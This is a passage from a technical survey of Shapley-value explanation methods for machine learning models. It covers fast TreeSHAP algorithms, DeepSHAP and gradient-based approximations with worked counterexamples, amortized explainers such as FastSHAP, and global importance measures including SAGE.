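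GPUTreeShap (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2022) had already adapted TreeSHAP to run on GPUs by processing many paths in parallel. It took 14.1 seconds for the same 1,000 images, while the GPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 2.4 seconds.

According to its release notes, XGBoost switched its TreeSHAP implementation to the quadrature method in version 3.3.0 (June 17, 2026). Version 3.4.1 (August 14, 2026) extended the depth settings of the GPU version. The shap library uses XGBoost's own code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so shap users get the new algorithm when they update XGBoost.

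### Faster algorithms for interventional values

In the interventional version, comparing each of the $n$ instances with each of the $B$ background rows takes the most time. A leaf's contribution depends only on which tests along its path the instance passes and which the background row passes. A path with at most $D$ tests has at most $2^D$ patterns of passing and failing. An algorithm can therefore count the background rows with each pattern, calculate the attributions for each possible instance pattern, and look up the result for every instance. The running time then grows with $n+B$ instead of $nB$.

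PLTreeShap, which Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023, was the first method to achieve this. Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF computes both versions of TreeSHAP from the same kind of table. They compared the methods on a network intrusion dataset, explaining about 3 million rows with about 4.9 million background rows. The model had 100 trees of depth 6:

| Method | Path-dependent | Interventional |
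|---|---|---|
| shap library | 51 minutes | 8 years (estimate) |
| Fast TreeSHAP version 2 | 373 seconds | – |
| PLTreeShap | – | 44 minutes |
| GPUTreeShap, graphics processor | 7.9 seconds | 3 months (estimate) |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor | 96 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, graphics processor | 3.3 seconds | 16 seconds |

The two longest times are extrapolations, and few analysts need millions of background rows. The CPU methods also ran without parallel computing. On a smaller fraud dataset, GPUTreeShap computed path-dependent values in 0.9 seconds, compared with 3.3 for WOODELF.

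The number of patterns grows quickly with depth. WOODELF and PLTreeShap use pairs of patterns, one for the instance and one for the background row. Pairs in which both fail the same test never reach the leaf, which leaves $3^D$ pairs at depth $D$. WOODELF-HD uses regularities in the table of pairs to reduce this factor to $D \cdot 2^D$. It was 33 times as fast as the previous best method at depth 12 and 162 times at depth 15. On a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory, it worked up to depth 21, whereas the original WOODELF ran out of memory beyond depth 15.

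These algorithms weaken the speed argument for choosing path-dependent values. In the network intrusion test, WOODELF took less than twice as long to compute interventional values as path-dependent ones on an ordinary processor. The path-dependent version is still convenient when no background data are available, but its attributions depend on the order in which the trees test the features.

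## DeepSHAP and gradient-based approximations for neural networks

Neural networks have no counterpart to TreeSHAP, because exact Shapley values are hard to compute for them even with a single baseline. But a network is built from simple operations, and we can work out Shapley values directly for many of these. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, computes Shapley values for each operation and combines them to approximate the network's marginal Shapley values.

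### The backward pass

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum $h$ of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,h)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

DeepSHAP runs the network once on the instance and once on a baseline, records every intermediate value, and then works backward from the output. At each operation, it divides the change in the result among the inputs according to their Shapley values. Suppose an operation with result $y$ has an input that equals $h_j$ for the instance and $h'_j$ for the baseline. Dividing that input's Shapley value by its change gives a multiplier:

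$$m_{h_j\to y}=\frac{\phi_{h_j}(y)}{h_j-h'_j}$$

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a function $g$ with one input, that input gets the whole change, so the multiplier is $(g(h)-g(h'))/(h-h')$. Max pooling, which returns the largest of $M$ inputs, also has a shortcut that takes time proportional to $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$.

A chain rule then combines the multipliers:

$$m_{x_i\to y}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to h_j}\,m_{h_j\to y},\qquad \hat\phi_i=m_{x_i\to y}\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

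DeepSHAP combines multipliers using the chain rule, just as training software combines derivatives to compute gradients. It therefore needs about one forward and one backward pass per background row, however many features there are. With 100 rows, that is about 100 passes in each direction, compared with the 62,000 model runs that the permutation explainer makes by default for 30 features.

DeepSHAP's attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proves this by induction. If the total is correct at one layer, and each operation divides its share completely among its inputs, the total is also correct at the layer before, whether or not the division is accurate.

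### Where the error enters

Consider the network $f=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and instance $(1,1)$:

| Features present | none | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first feature adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The second feature adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

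DeepSHAP uses only the first and last columns. The sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1. Multiplying by the weights gives attributions of 2 and −1. These attributions and the exact Shapley values both add up to 1, so checking local accuracy doesn't reveal the error.

A multiplier of 1 implies that the ReLU's output always changes as much as its input. But when only $x_2$ is present, the sum falls to −1 and the output stays at 0. DeepSHAP has the correct Shapley values for the weighted sum and for the ReLU, and the error comes from combining them. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but this network has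 one of each and is a counterexample.

Inputs that cancel out can receive zero attribution. For $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ at the same instance, the exact Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5. But $x_1-x_2$ is 0 for both the baseline and the instance, so the multiplier would be 0/0. Chen, Lundberg and Lee's formula sets such quotients to zero, so both features get attributions of zero.

DeepLIFT, the earlier method on which DeepSHAP is based, has two rules for nonlinear functions. The Rescale rule is the one used so far. The RevealCancel rule separates the inputs that raise the sum from those that lower it, computes exact Shapley values for these two groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the sum. In both examples above, each group has only one member, so RevealCancel gives the exact values. It doesn't help when all the inputs change the sum in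 the same direction. For $\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-1)$, the exact values are 1.5 and 0.5, but both rules give 1.33 and 0.67. Using more groups would reduce the error, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

Even exact Shapley values for every unit would not be enough in a deeper network. These two networks give the same output whenever all three features are between 0 and 1:

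$$f=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)+x_3-1\big),\qquad g=\max(0,\ x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$$

With a baseline of all zeros and an instance of all ones, the output rises from 0 to 1 only if all three features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. DeepSHAP gives 1/3 each for $g$. For $f$, it divides the increase equally between $x_3$ and the inner unit, then divides the inner unit's half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/4 each and $x_3$ gets 1/2. Like path-dependent TreeSHAP, DeepSHAP can therefore give different attributions for the same predictions depending on how the model is built.

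### One baseline or many

The original version of DeepSHAP used the average input as its only baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, corrected this by computing attributions for each background row separately and averaging them:

$$\hat\phi_i(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\hat\phi_i\big(x,\,x^{(b)}\big)$$

Using the average background input as a single baseline gives the same attributions as averaging over separate baselines when the model is linear, but not in general. Suppose a network returns $\max(0,x)$, the background values are −1 and 1, and the instance is 1. The output for the instance is 1 and the average output over the background is 0.5, so the attribution should be 0.5. Using the average input, 0, as the baseline gives 1. The older single-baseline procedure remains in use, for instance in *On the interpretability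 of neural network decoders* (2025).

A single baseline also gives zero attribution to every feature that matches it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed this with an image classifier and pictures of dark objects, including a horse and an ostrich. The dark pixels got little attribution with an all-black baseline and much more with 1,000 random training images as baselines.

The background also determines what a prediction is compared with. In the 2021 paper, a network predicted whether people would die within 15 years. When the background was the general population, a 74-year-old man's age and sex accounted for much of his predicted risk. When it was other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered more. Both explanations are valid, but a doctor would probably want the second.

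The same chain rule can connect models of different types or models that belong to different companies. For example, a lender whose model uses another company's credit score can compute an attribution for the score and send it to that company, which divides it among the score's inputs. Neither company has to reveal its model, but both must use the same background applicants. The result is an approximation because the credit company divides the attribution as if the lender's model responded linearly to the score.

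### Expected gradients

The shap library's GradientExplainer estimates expected gradients, which start from a method called integrated gradients. Integrated gradients moves from a baseline to the instance along a straight line, averages the model's gradient along the way, and multiplies each component by the feature's total change. Expected gradients also averages over baselines $x'$ drawn from the background data:

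$$\phi_i^{\text{EG}}=\mathbb E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. To estimate this, we repeatedly draw a background row and a value of $\alpha$, compute one gradient, and average the results. A version called GradientSHAP also adds random noise to the input, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

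For each baseline, the straight-line average is the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. If each feature's change is cut into many small pieces that arrive in random order, about half of each feature's change has happened by the time half the pieces have arrived, so all the features move together along the line. In the ordinary Shapley value, each feature's change arrives all at once. When a feature arrives halfway through, each of the other features is equally likely to have its baseline value or its instance value, but never a value in between.

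The Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values agree when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. They also agree when the model is linear in each feature with the others held fixed, as $x_1x_2$ is, because averaging the model over random mixtures of baseline and instance values then gives the same result as evaluating it at the values in between. They disagree for $x_1^2x_2$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and instance $(1,1)$, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, since both are needed for any output. The Aumann–Shapley value gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, as if it split the output equally among three factors, two of which belong to $x_1$.

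In the ReLU example, the ReLU is active along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the gradient there is always $(2,-1)$ and expected gradients gives 2 and −1, as DeepSHAP does. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is close to the Shapley values. The 2026 vision paper lists roughly linear behaviour between the baseline and the input among GradientSHAP's assumptions. This model is exactly linear along that line, but that is not enough to recover the Shapley values, which also depend on the model's output at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, off the line.

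One advantage of expected gradients over DeepSHAP is that it depends only on the function a network computes, so it gives 1/3 to each feature in both three-feature networks above.

GradientSHAP's attributions add up to the correct total only on average. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the correct total is 1, but a single draw of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives each feature an attribution of $\alpha$, so the sum can be anywhere from 0 to 2. With 100 draws, the sum has a standard error of about 0.06. A large gap between the sum and the correct total suggests that the estimate needs more draws, but these bring it closer to the Aumann–Shapley value, not the Shapley value.

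The method also needs a model with gradients, which rules out trees, and it treats every feature as continuous. Along the line, a yes-or-no feature can take a value of 0.5, which may never have appeared in the training data.

### DASP and ShapNets

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), from Ancona and colleagues, averages over coalitions without listing them. For each feature and each coalition size $k$, it treats the coalition of other features as random. A weighted sum in the first layer is then also random, and approximately normal. If $n$ other features contribute amounts with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to the full sum, and absent features are set to zero, the random sum has

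$$\text{mean}=k\mu,\qquad \text{variance}=k\sigma^2\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

DASP passes the mean and variance through each later layer using formulas for that type of layer. The variance matters because a ReLU is not linear. If its input averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its output averages about 0.4, although the ReLU of the average input is 0. DASP runs this propagation with and without the feature being explained, takes the difference in expected output, and averages the differences over coalition sizes. In the two-feature ReLU example, there is only one possible coalition of each size, so DASP gives the exact values of 1.5 and −0.5.

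With 18 features, there are 324 combinations of feature and coalition size, compared with 262,144 coalitions, and an analyst can save time by using only some of the sizes. The method is not guaranteed to be accurate. Chen and colleagues, in their review of estimators, trace its bias to the assumption that the inputs to each layer are independent, which is false inside a network because units in the same layer depend on the same features. The original method also requires a zero baseline and covers only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling.

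*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) changes the network instead. Each unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, so computing its exact Shapley values takes little computation. Networks with one hidden layer have exact baseline Shapley values but predict less accurately than ordinary deep networks. Adding layers improves the predictions but makes the attributions approximate. The values 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the three-feature example show the kind of error that appears when exact values for small units are combined across layers.

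### How large the errors are

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods with exact or heavily sampled Shapley values on three networks:

| Task | Features | Predictions | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | Exact |
| Classifying DNA sequences | 200 | 50 | About 800,000 sampling iterations per prediction |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 784 | 50 | Sampling, about 6 million evaluations |

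The comparison with DASP used a zero baseline, which makes DeepSHAP the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. On all three tasks, DASP came closer to the reference values than either DeepLIFT rule, integrated gradients, or hiding one feature at a time. On the DNA task, the best backward method used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the final dense layer. Sampling methods eventually became more accurate than DASP but needed many more evaluations. These results are good evidence that DeepSHAP is less accurate than DASP on small networks, but the network designs date from 2019 or earlier and the comparison doesn't cover averaging over background rows.

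Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) compared three attribution rules on the function $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$, with inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. Over 100 instances, a modified RevealCancel rule produced attributions much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel did.

Most of the evidence for DeepSHAP comes from ablation tests, which replace the features with the largest attributions and measure how far the output moves. In the 2021 paper, DeepSHAP explained a system in which a neural network extracted features from images and a tree ensemble classified them. It did about as well as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method and better than KernelSHAP and LIME, and was at least ten times faster. But these tests depend only on how a method ranks the features. In the ReLU example, DeepSHAP's attributions of 2 and −1 rank the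 features in the same order as the exact values of 1.5 and −0.5, so both would get the same score.

### Checking the results in practice

DeepExplainer, the shap library's implementation of DeepSHAP, checks by default whether the attributions add up to the model's output and raises an error if the gap is too large. Since DeepSHAP's rules preserve the total, a failure points to rounding or to an operation the software doesn't handle correctly. For example, if a program has no rule for squaring a number and uses the ordinary gradient instead, a feature that goes from 0 to 1 gets an attribution of 2, although the output rises by only 1. Turning off the check suppresses the error but doesn't correct the attributions.

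Transformers contain operations that are not on Lundberg and Lee's list of easy components. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. There is a simple rule for this step. For a product $ab$ with baseline values $a'$ and $b'$, the Shapley value of $a$ is $(a-a')(b+b')/2$. But attention also uses the softmax function, where each output depends on all the inputs, so a rule for functions of one input doesn't apply. The comparison on DistilBERT and ViT16 described earlier covered only model-agnostic estimators, so it did not measure the accuracy of DeepSHAP or expected gradients on transformers.

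DeepSHAP returns the same values every time for a fixed background, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal its bias either. A better check is to compare its values for a few instances with those from an unbiased sampling method that uses the same background rows. In the ReLU example, averaging over one ordering and its reverse gives the exact values.

For small enough networks, the guaranteed bounds of Boetius and colleagues can prove an attribution wrong. In the ReLU example, considering the cases $x_2=0$ and $x_2=1$ separately gives $x_1$ an attribution of exactly 1.5, which rules out DeepSHAP's value of 2.

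Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend DeepSHAP for debugging models and finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using either a method with stronger guarantees, run to completion, or a model that people can interpret directly.

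## Models trained to predict Shapley values

The model-agnostic estimators described so far start afresh for each instance, even if it is nearly identical to the previous one. Amortization spreads the computation over many instances by training a neural network, the explainer, to take an instance and return its $d$ attributions. Training requires a lot of computation, but each later explanation needs only one forward pass.

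Training a network on exact Shapley values would require computing them for thousands of instances, which takes too much computation. FastSHAP uses a loss that is smallest at the Shapley values, so it needs no targets. Stochastic amortization uses targets that are noisy but quick to compute.

### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained an explainer on the weighted regression that KernelSHAP solves separately for each instance. A simplified training step looks like this:

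1. Draw an instance from the training data and, for a classifier, the class to explain.
2. Run the explainer to get $d$ attributions.
3. Compare their sum with the total that local accuracy requires, and add an equal share of the gap to each attribution.
4. Draw a coalition $S$ with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, and evaluate $v(S)$.
5. Adjust the explainer's parameters slightly to reduce the squared error

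$$\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\Big]^2$$

Suppose the explainer returns 20 for the loan applicant's income, 0 for debt and 4 for credit history. These values add up to 24 but must total 30, so the correction adds 2 to each and gives 22, 2 and 6. The squared distance from the true values (26, −4 and 8) falls from 68 to 56. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the distance.

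If the sampled coalition is income and debt, its value is 16 points above the base value. The explainer's attributions for the two add up to 24, so the squared error is 64. Reducing this error means lowering the attributions for income and debt and raising the one for credit history. This moves income's attribution away from its Shapley value, but other coalitions raise it again. Averaged over all six coalitions, the changes raise the attributions for income and credit history and lower the one for debt, each in proportion to its distance from the Shapley value.

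FastSHAP needs no exact Shapley values as targets because, for any one instance, the average loss over coalitions is smallest at the Shapley values, as in KernelSHAP. The explainer may be trained on only a few dozen coalitions at a time for each instance, but similar instances have similar attributions, so training on one improves the estimates for others. With enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, the explainer would return exact Shapley values for instances from the training distribution.

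In their experiments on tabular data, Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 coalitions per instance and used paired sampling. The correction worked best when applied during both training and use. On census data, the average distance from the reference values was 0.023 with the correction at both stages, 0.041 with it only during use, and 0.050 without it.

By default, FastSHAP gets coalition values from a surrogate, a second model trained on inputs with hidden features, like the one Frye and colleagues used. The surrogate needs one run per coalition instead of one per background row, but the resulting attributions are conditional. FastSHAP also works with marginal and baseline value functions, which Jethani and colleagues tested on bank marketing data.

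They compared FastSHAP with sampling methods on datasets of news articles (60 features), census records (12) and company bankruptcies (96). This table shows how many evaluations per instance the other methods needed to match its accuracy:

| Method | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 250–1,000 |
| Independent orderings | 300–1,000 |
| Reversed pairs of orderings | 200–500 |

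These counts leave out the computation needed for training. The comparison also predates Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP, which need fewer evaluations for the same accuracy. The census data have only 12 features, so an analyst could compute exact values from all 4,096 coalitions without an explainer network.

### ViT Shapley

The case for amortization is stronger for images, which a vision transformer typically divides into 196 patches. In the transformer's attention layers, each patch receives information from the others. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed patches by setting their attention scores to a large negative number, so that the remaining patches receive no information from them.

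A classifier trained only on whole images may make poor predictions on incomplete ones. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images and used it as the surrogate. To build the explainer, they started from this copy, added an attention layer and three further layers that produce one attribution per patch and class, and then trained the whole network with FastSHAP's loss.

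The explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 evaluations per image. Training took about 19 hours on two graphics processors for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 60 hours for MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays. Once trained, the explainer took about 10 milliseconds per image.

ViT Shapley also did better than attention-based and gradient-based methods in ablation tests. These tests somewhat favour Shapley values, because the fine-tuned classifier used to evaluate images with patches removed also defines the game. The comparison with KernelSHAP is better evidence that the explainer estimates Shapley values accurately.

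Covert and colleagues also proved that the training loss limits the explainer's error. If the attributions satisfy local accuracy, their proof leads to an exact relation for the mean squared error:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2=2H_{d-1}\,(L-L^*)$$

Here $L$ is the explainer's average loss, $L^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$. In the loan example, the attributions 22, 2 and 6 have an average loss of 65.2, and the exact values have a loss of 46.5. The factor $2H_2=3$ gives a squared error of 56, as before.

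The exact values have a loss of 46.5 because no additive model can fit the interactions. We normally don't know $L^*$, so a high loss may mean that the attributions are poor or that the game has strong interactions. We can still use the loss to compare two explainers of the same game, because $L^*$ cancels when we subtract one loss from the other.

### Learning from noisy estimates

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces the special loss with ordinary regression. The analyst runs a low-compute estimator once on each training instance and trains the explainer to predict the results.

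Noise in the targets doesn't change what the explainer should learn, provided it averages out to zero. If $\tilde\phi_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $\phi_i$ and the explainer predicts $a$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(a-\tilde\phi_i)^2\big]=(a-\phi_i)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\phi_i)$$

The variance doesn't depend on $a$, so the best prediction is still $\phi_i$. For example, an estimate of debt's attribution from a single random ordering is −10, −4 or 5, with a mean of −4 and a variance of 45. Predicting −4 gives an expected loss of 45, and predicting −3 gives 46. Each real instance has only one noisy target, so the explainer has to average out the noise across similar instances.

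If the estimator is biased, the best prediction shifts by the amount of the bias. An explainer trained on estimates that were 3 points too high on average would learn to predict −1 for debt, however many targets it was trained on. In the experiments, SGD-Shapley, a biased method that solves KernelSHAP's regression by gradient descent, had the lowest squared error of the three estimators tested. But explainers trained on its estimates were less accurate than the estimates themselves. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP had larger errors but little or no bias, and explainers trained on their estimates were more accurate than those estimates.

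An explainer trained on KernelSHAP estimates that used 512 evaluations per Imagenette image was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000. With equal computation, stochastic amortization and FastSHAP had similar errors, with FastSHAP slightly ahead at the largest budget. Stochastic amortization is simpler and can use any unbiased estimator, but very noisy targets can still make training fail, and the number of evaluations the targets need is hard to know in advance.

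### When training pays off

If training takes time $T$, the old method takes $t_{\text{old}}$ per explanation and the explainer takes $t_{\text{new}}$, training pays off after

$$n=\frac{T}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}$$

explanations. Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP on Imagenette and on CIFAR-10, a larger collection of small photographs. Training took 146 minutes for Imagenette and 694 for CIFAR-10, and explaining 1,000 images then took about 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP took 1,090 and 454 minutes for the same number of images. From their timings, we calculate these break-even points:

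| Alternative to FastSHAP | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 135 images | 1,530 images |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 125 images | 720 images |
| DeepSHAP | 24,500 images | 130,000 images |

In the middle row, FastSHAP's training time is assumed to include training the surrogate, which KernelSHAP also needs in that comparison. Because DeepSHAP is so fast, speed alone would justify training FastSHAP only for a very large number of explanations.

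These figures compare running times without holding accuracy equal. At equal accuracy, the estimated break-even point between ViT Shapley and KernelSHAP is about 250 images. Training ViT Shapley on 9,469 Imagenette images for 100 passes, with 32 coalitions per image in each pass, takes about 30 million evaluations, and KernelSHAP would use that many to explain about 250 images at 120,000 each. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to update the explainer, and the break-even point would be higher against a more efficient estimator than KernelSHAP.

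Stochastic amortization can be worthwhile even for a small dataset, because the explainer can be trained on the same images it will explain. In the 2024 experiments, KernelSHAP used 2,440 evaluations per image. The explainer's training targets used 2,257, and the difference accounted for the compute needed for up to 50 passes of training. The explainer was more accurate than KernelSHAP at every dataset size tested, from 250 images to about 10,000.

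### Errors that are hard to see

A sampling estimator runs the model on the instance it is explaining, whereas a trained explainer may not run the model at all, or may run it only to make the attributions add up to the correct total. The trained explainer's attributions therefore depend on what it learned from other instances. The guarantees for FastSHAP cover only instances from the training distribution. ViT Shapley and stochastic amortization did well on held-out images, but those images came from the same datasets as the training images. If an explainer is trained on applicants who earn between 20,000 and 80,000, there is no comparable evidence that its attributions would be accurate for someone who earns 500,000.

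Sampling also gives a standard error for each instance, and more evaluations reduce it. An explainer returns the same numbers every time we run it, and its average error on a test set doesn't show whether a particular explanation is accurate. The squared error can even fall while the feature rankings get worse, as happened when Covert and colleagues trained explainers to predict Banzhaf values in the 2024 study. A few images with large attributions dominated the loss, so the explainer could achieve a low loss by predicting values near zero for the rest. Shapley values were less affected because local accuracy keeps their scale more consistent between images.

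An explainer that gives similar results each time it is trained may still be inaccurate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports an explainer for text classifiers that gave stable results across five random training samples, even with only 10% of the data. Its correlation with the reference values was 0.61 on Yelp reviews and 0.42 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The reference values were also approximations, which may account for part of the disagreement. The paper also reports that the explainer transferred to other domains, so a change of data doesn't always require retraining.

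A change in the explained model is a more serious problem. Suppose the bank revises its model so that debt lowers our applicant's score by 6 more points in every coalition, and the prediction falls from 70 to 64. The correct attributions are now 26, −10 and 8. An explainer trained on the old model still returns 26, −4 and 8, and the correction then subtracts 2 from each, giving 24, −6 and 6. These add up to the required 24 points, so they would pass a check of local accuracy, although two thirds of the change has gone to features whose effects stayed the same.

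The analyst therefore has to retrain the explainer whenever the model or the value function changes (for example, through a new comparison group), and the break-even count then starts again. Before relying on an explainer, it makes sense to run an unbiased sampling method on a random selection of recent instances and compare the results. For a decision with serious consequences, the analyst can sample that instance directly, which also gives an error estimate but takes the usual amount of computation.

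### Explainers that need no separate training

Building the attributions into the predictive model avoids the need to keep a separate explainer up to date. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) describes ViaSHAP, a network that learns to output Shapley values and adds them up to make its prediction. Local accuracy only requires the attributions to have the right sum, so training also has to push them toward Shapley values. Alkhatib and colleagues report that a version using Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of the function on each connection, predicted about as well as leading methods for tabular data. Its explanations were significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's on tables and images. A bank could not use ViaSHAP to explain its existing model and would have to replace that model.

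Tabular foundation models are pretrained, which allows the training to be shared across datasets. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends ViaSHAP's approach to such a model, which then produces attributions along with its predictions.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, only to estimate the values of coalitions. The analyst still has to evaluate enough coalitions to compute the attributions.

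*ExplainerPFN* (2026) uses a pretrained model to estimate SHAP values without access to the model being explained. This could help someone outside a company who can see its decisions but cannot run its model. However, the method cannot recover marginal Shapley values in general. The three models in the earlier example with two identical features have different marginal attributions but make the same predictions on real cases, so no amount of pretraining would let an explainer distinguish them from those predictions. Their conditional attributions are the same, so estimating conditional attributions without access to the model is at least possible.

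## From single predictions to global importance

Once an analyst has SHAP values for many instances, the usual next step is to average their sizes. For $n$ instances, the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$ is

$$I_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|$$

Suppose again that a linear model adds half a point to the score for each thousand of income, and that incomes have a standard deviation of 20 thousand. If incomes follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute SHAP value of income is 8 points, so income moves a score up or down from the base value by 8 points on average. Without the absolute values, the positive and negative attributions would average to zero.

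Taking absolute values discards some of the guarantees of Shapley values. The scores no longer add up to a meaningful total, and additivity fails. For example, if one tree adds 5 points for high earners and another subtracts the same 5 points, income has no effect on the sum of the trees, even though its mean absolute SHAP value is positive in each tree.

Sampling error also raises the score, because errors in both directions count as positive. Suppose a feature's exact SHAP values are all zero, but KernelSHAP estimates them with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.67 points. The feature's mean absolute SHAP will then be about 0.53, however many instances we average.

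### Reading the plots

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values has one bar per feature. A beeswarm plot, also called a summary plot, has one row per feature and one dot per instance in each row. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Dots pile up where many instances have similar SHAP values.

The beeswarm plot separates common small effects from rare large ones. Suppose a blood test result adds 20 points to the risk scores of 5% of patients. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 1.9, the same as that of a feature that divides patients into equal halves whose scores differ by 3.8 points. The two features have equal bars in a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, but in the beeswarm plot the blood test has a few dots far to the right. Lundberg and colleagues found many rare, large effects in their model of mortality risk,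 all of which raised the predicted risk.

A dependence plot puts a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the kidney disease model of Lundberg and colleagues, the predicted risk began to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125. In the mortality model, SHAP values differed among people with a blood pressure of 180, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

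Lundberg and colleagues interpret this vertical spread as evidence of interactions. That is correct for marginal values, but conditional values can spread out even when the model has no interactions. In the earlier example where the model returns income and ignores spending, the conditional attribution of income is $x_1-0.4x_2$, so people with the same income get different attributions if their spending differs. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is partly conditional, so its spread can come from interactions or from dependence between features.

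### SAGE

A feature can move predictions a long way without making them more accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) to measure how much each feature contributes to accuracy. SAGE applies Shapley's rule to the reduction in expected loss, where the loss $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction:

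$$v_f(S)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_\emptyset,Y)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $f_\emptyset$ is the average prediction, and $f_S$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are present. The definition uses conditional expectations, but in practice Covert and colleagues draw absent features from their marginal distribution.

Suppose the outcome is $y=x_1$ but the model predicts $x_1+x_2$, and the features are independent and standard normal. The SHAP values for an instance are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so both features have a mean absolute SHAP of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. With squared error as the loss, the SAGE game is

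| Features present | Prediction | Expected squared error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| both | $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

The first feature reduces the error by 1 whether it is added first or second, and the second feature increases it by 1 in either order. The SAGE values are therefore +1 and −1. They add up to zero because this model is no more accurate than predicting the average for everyone.

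By additivity, a SAGE value is the average of the SHAP values we would get by explaining each instance's loss. The sampling algorithm estimates this average directly:

1. Draw a row $(x,y)$ from the data and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the model's average prediction and compute its loss for this row.
3. Add the features one at a time. After each addition, average the model's output over several random draws of the absent features and compute the loss of that average.
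4. Credit each feature with the fall in loss when it joined.
5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average each feature's credits.

For example, if the row is $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with $y=1$ and $x_1$ comes first, the prediction goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. The loss goes from 1 to 0 and then to 0.25, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 1 and $x_2$ gets −0.25.

Covert and colleagues suggest the same stopping rule that *permshap* uses, based on the largest standard error. In their experiments, explaining the loss of every instance separately took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their method, because that approach estimates each local value accurately before averaging.

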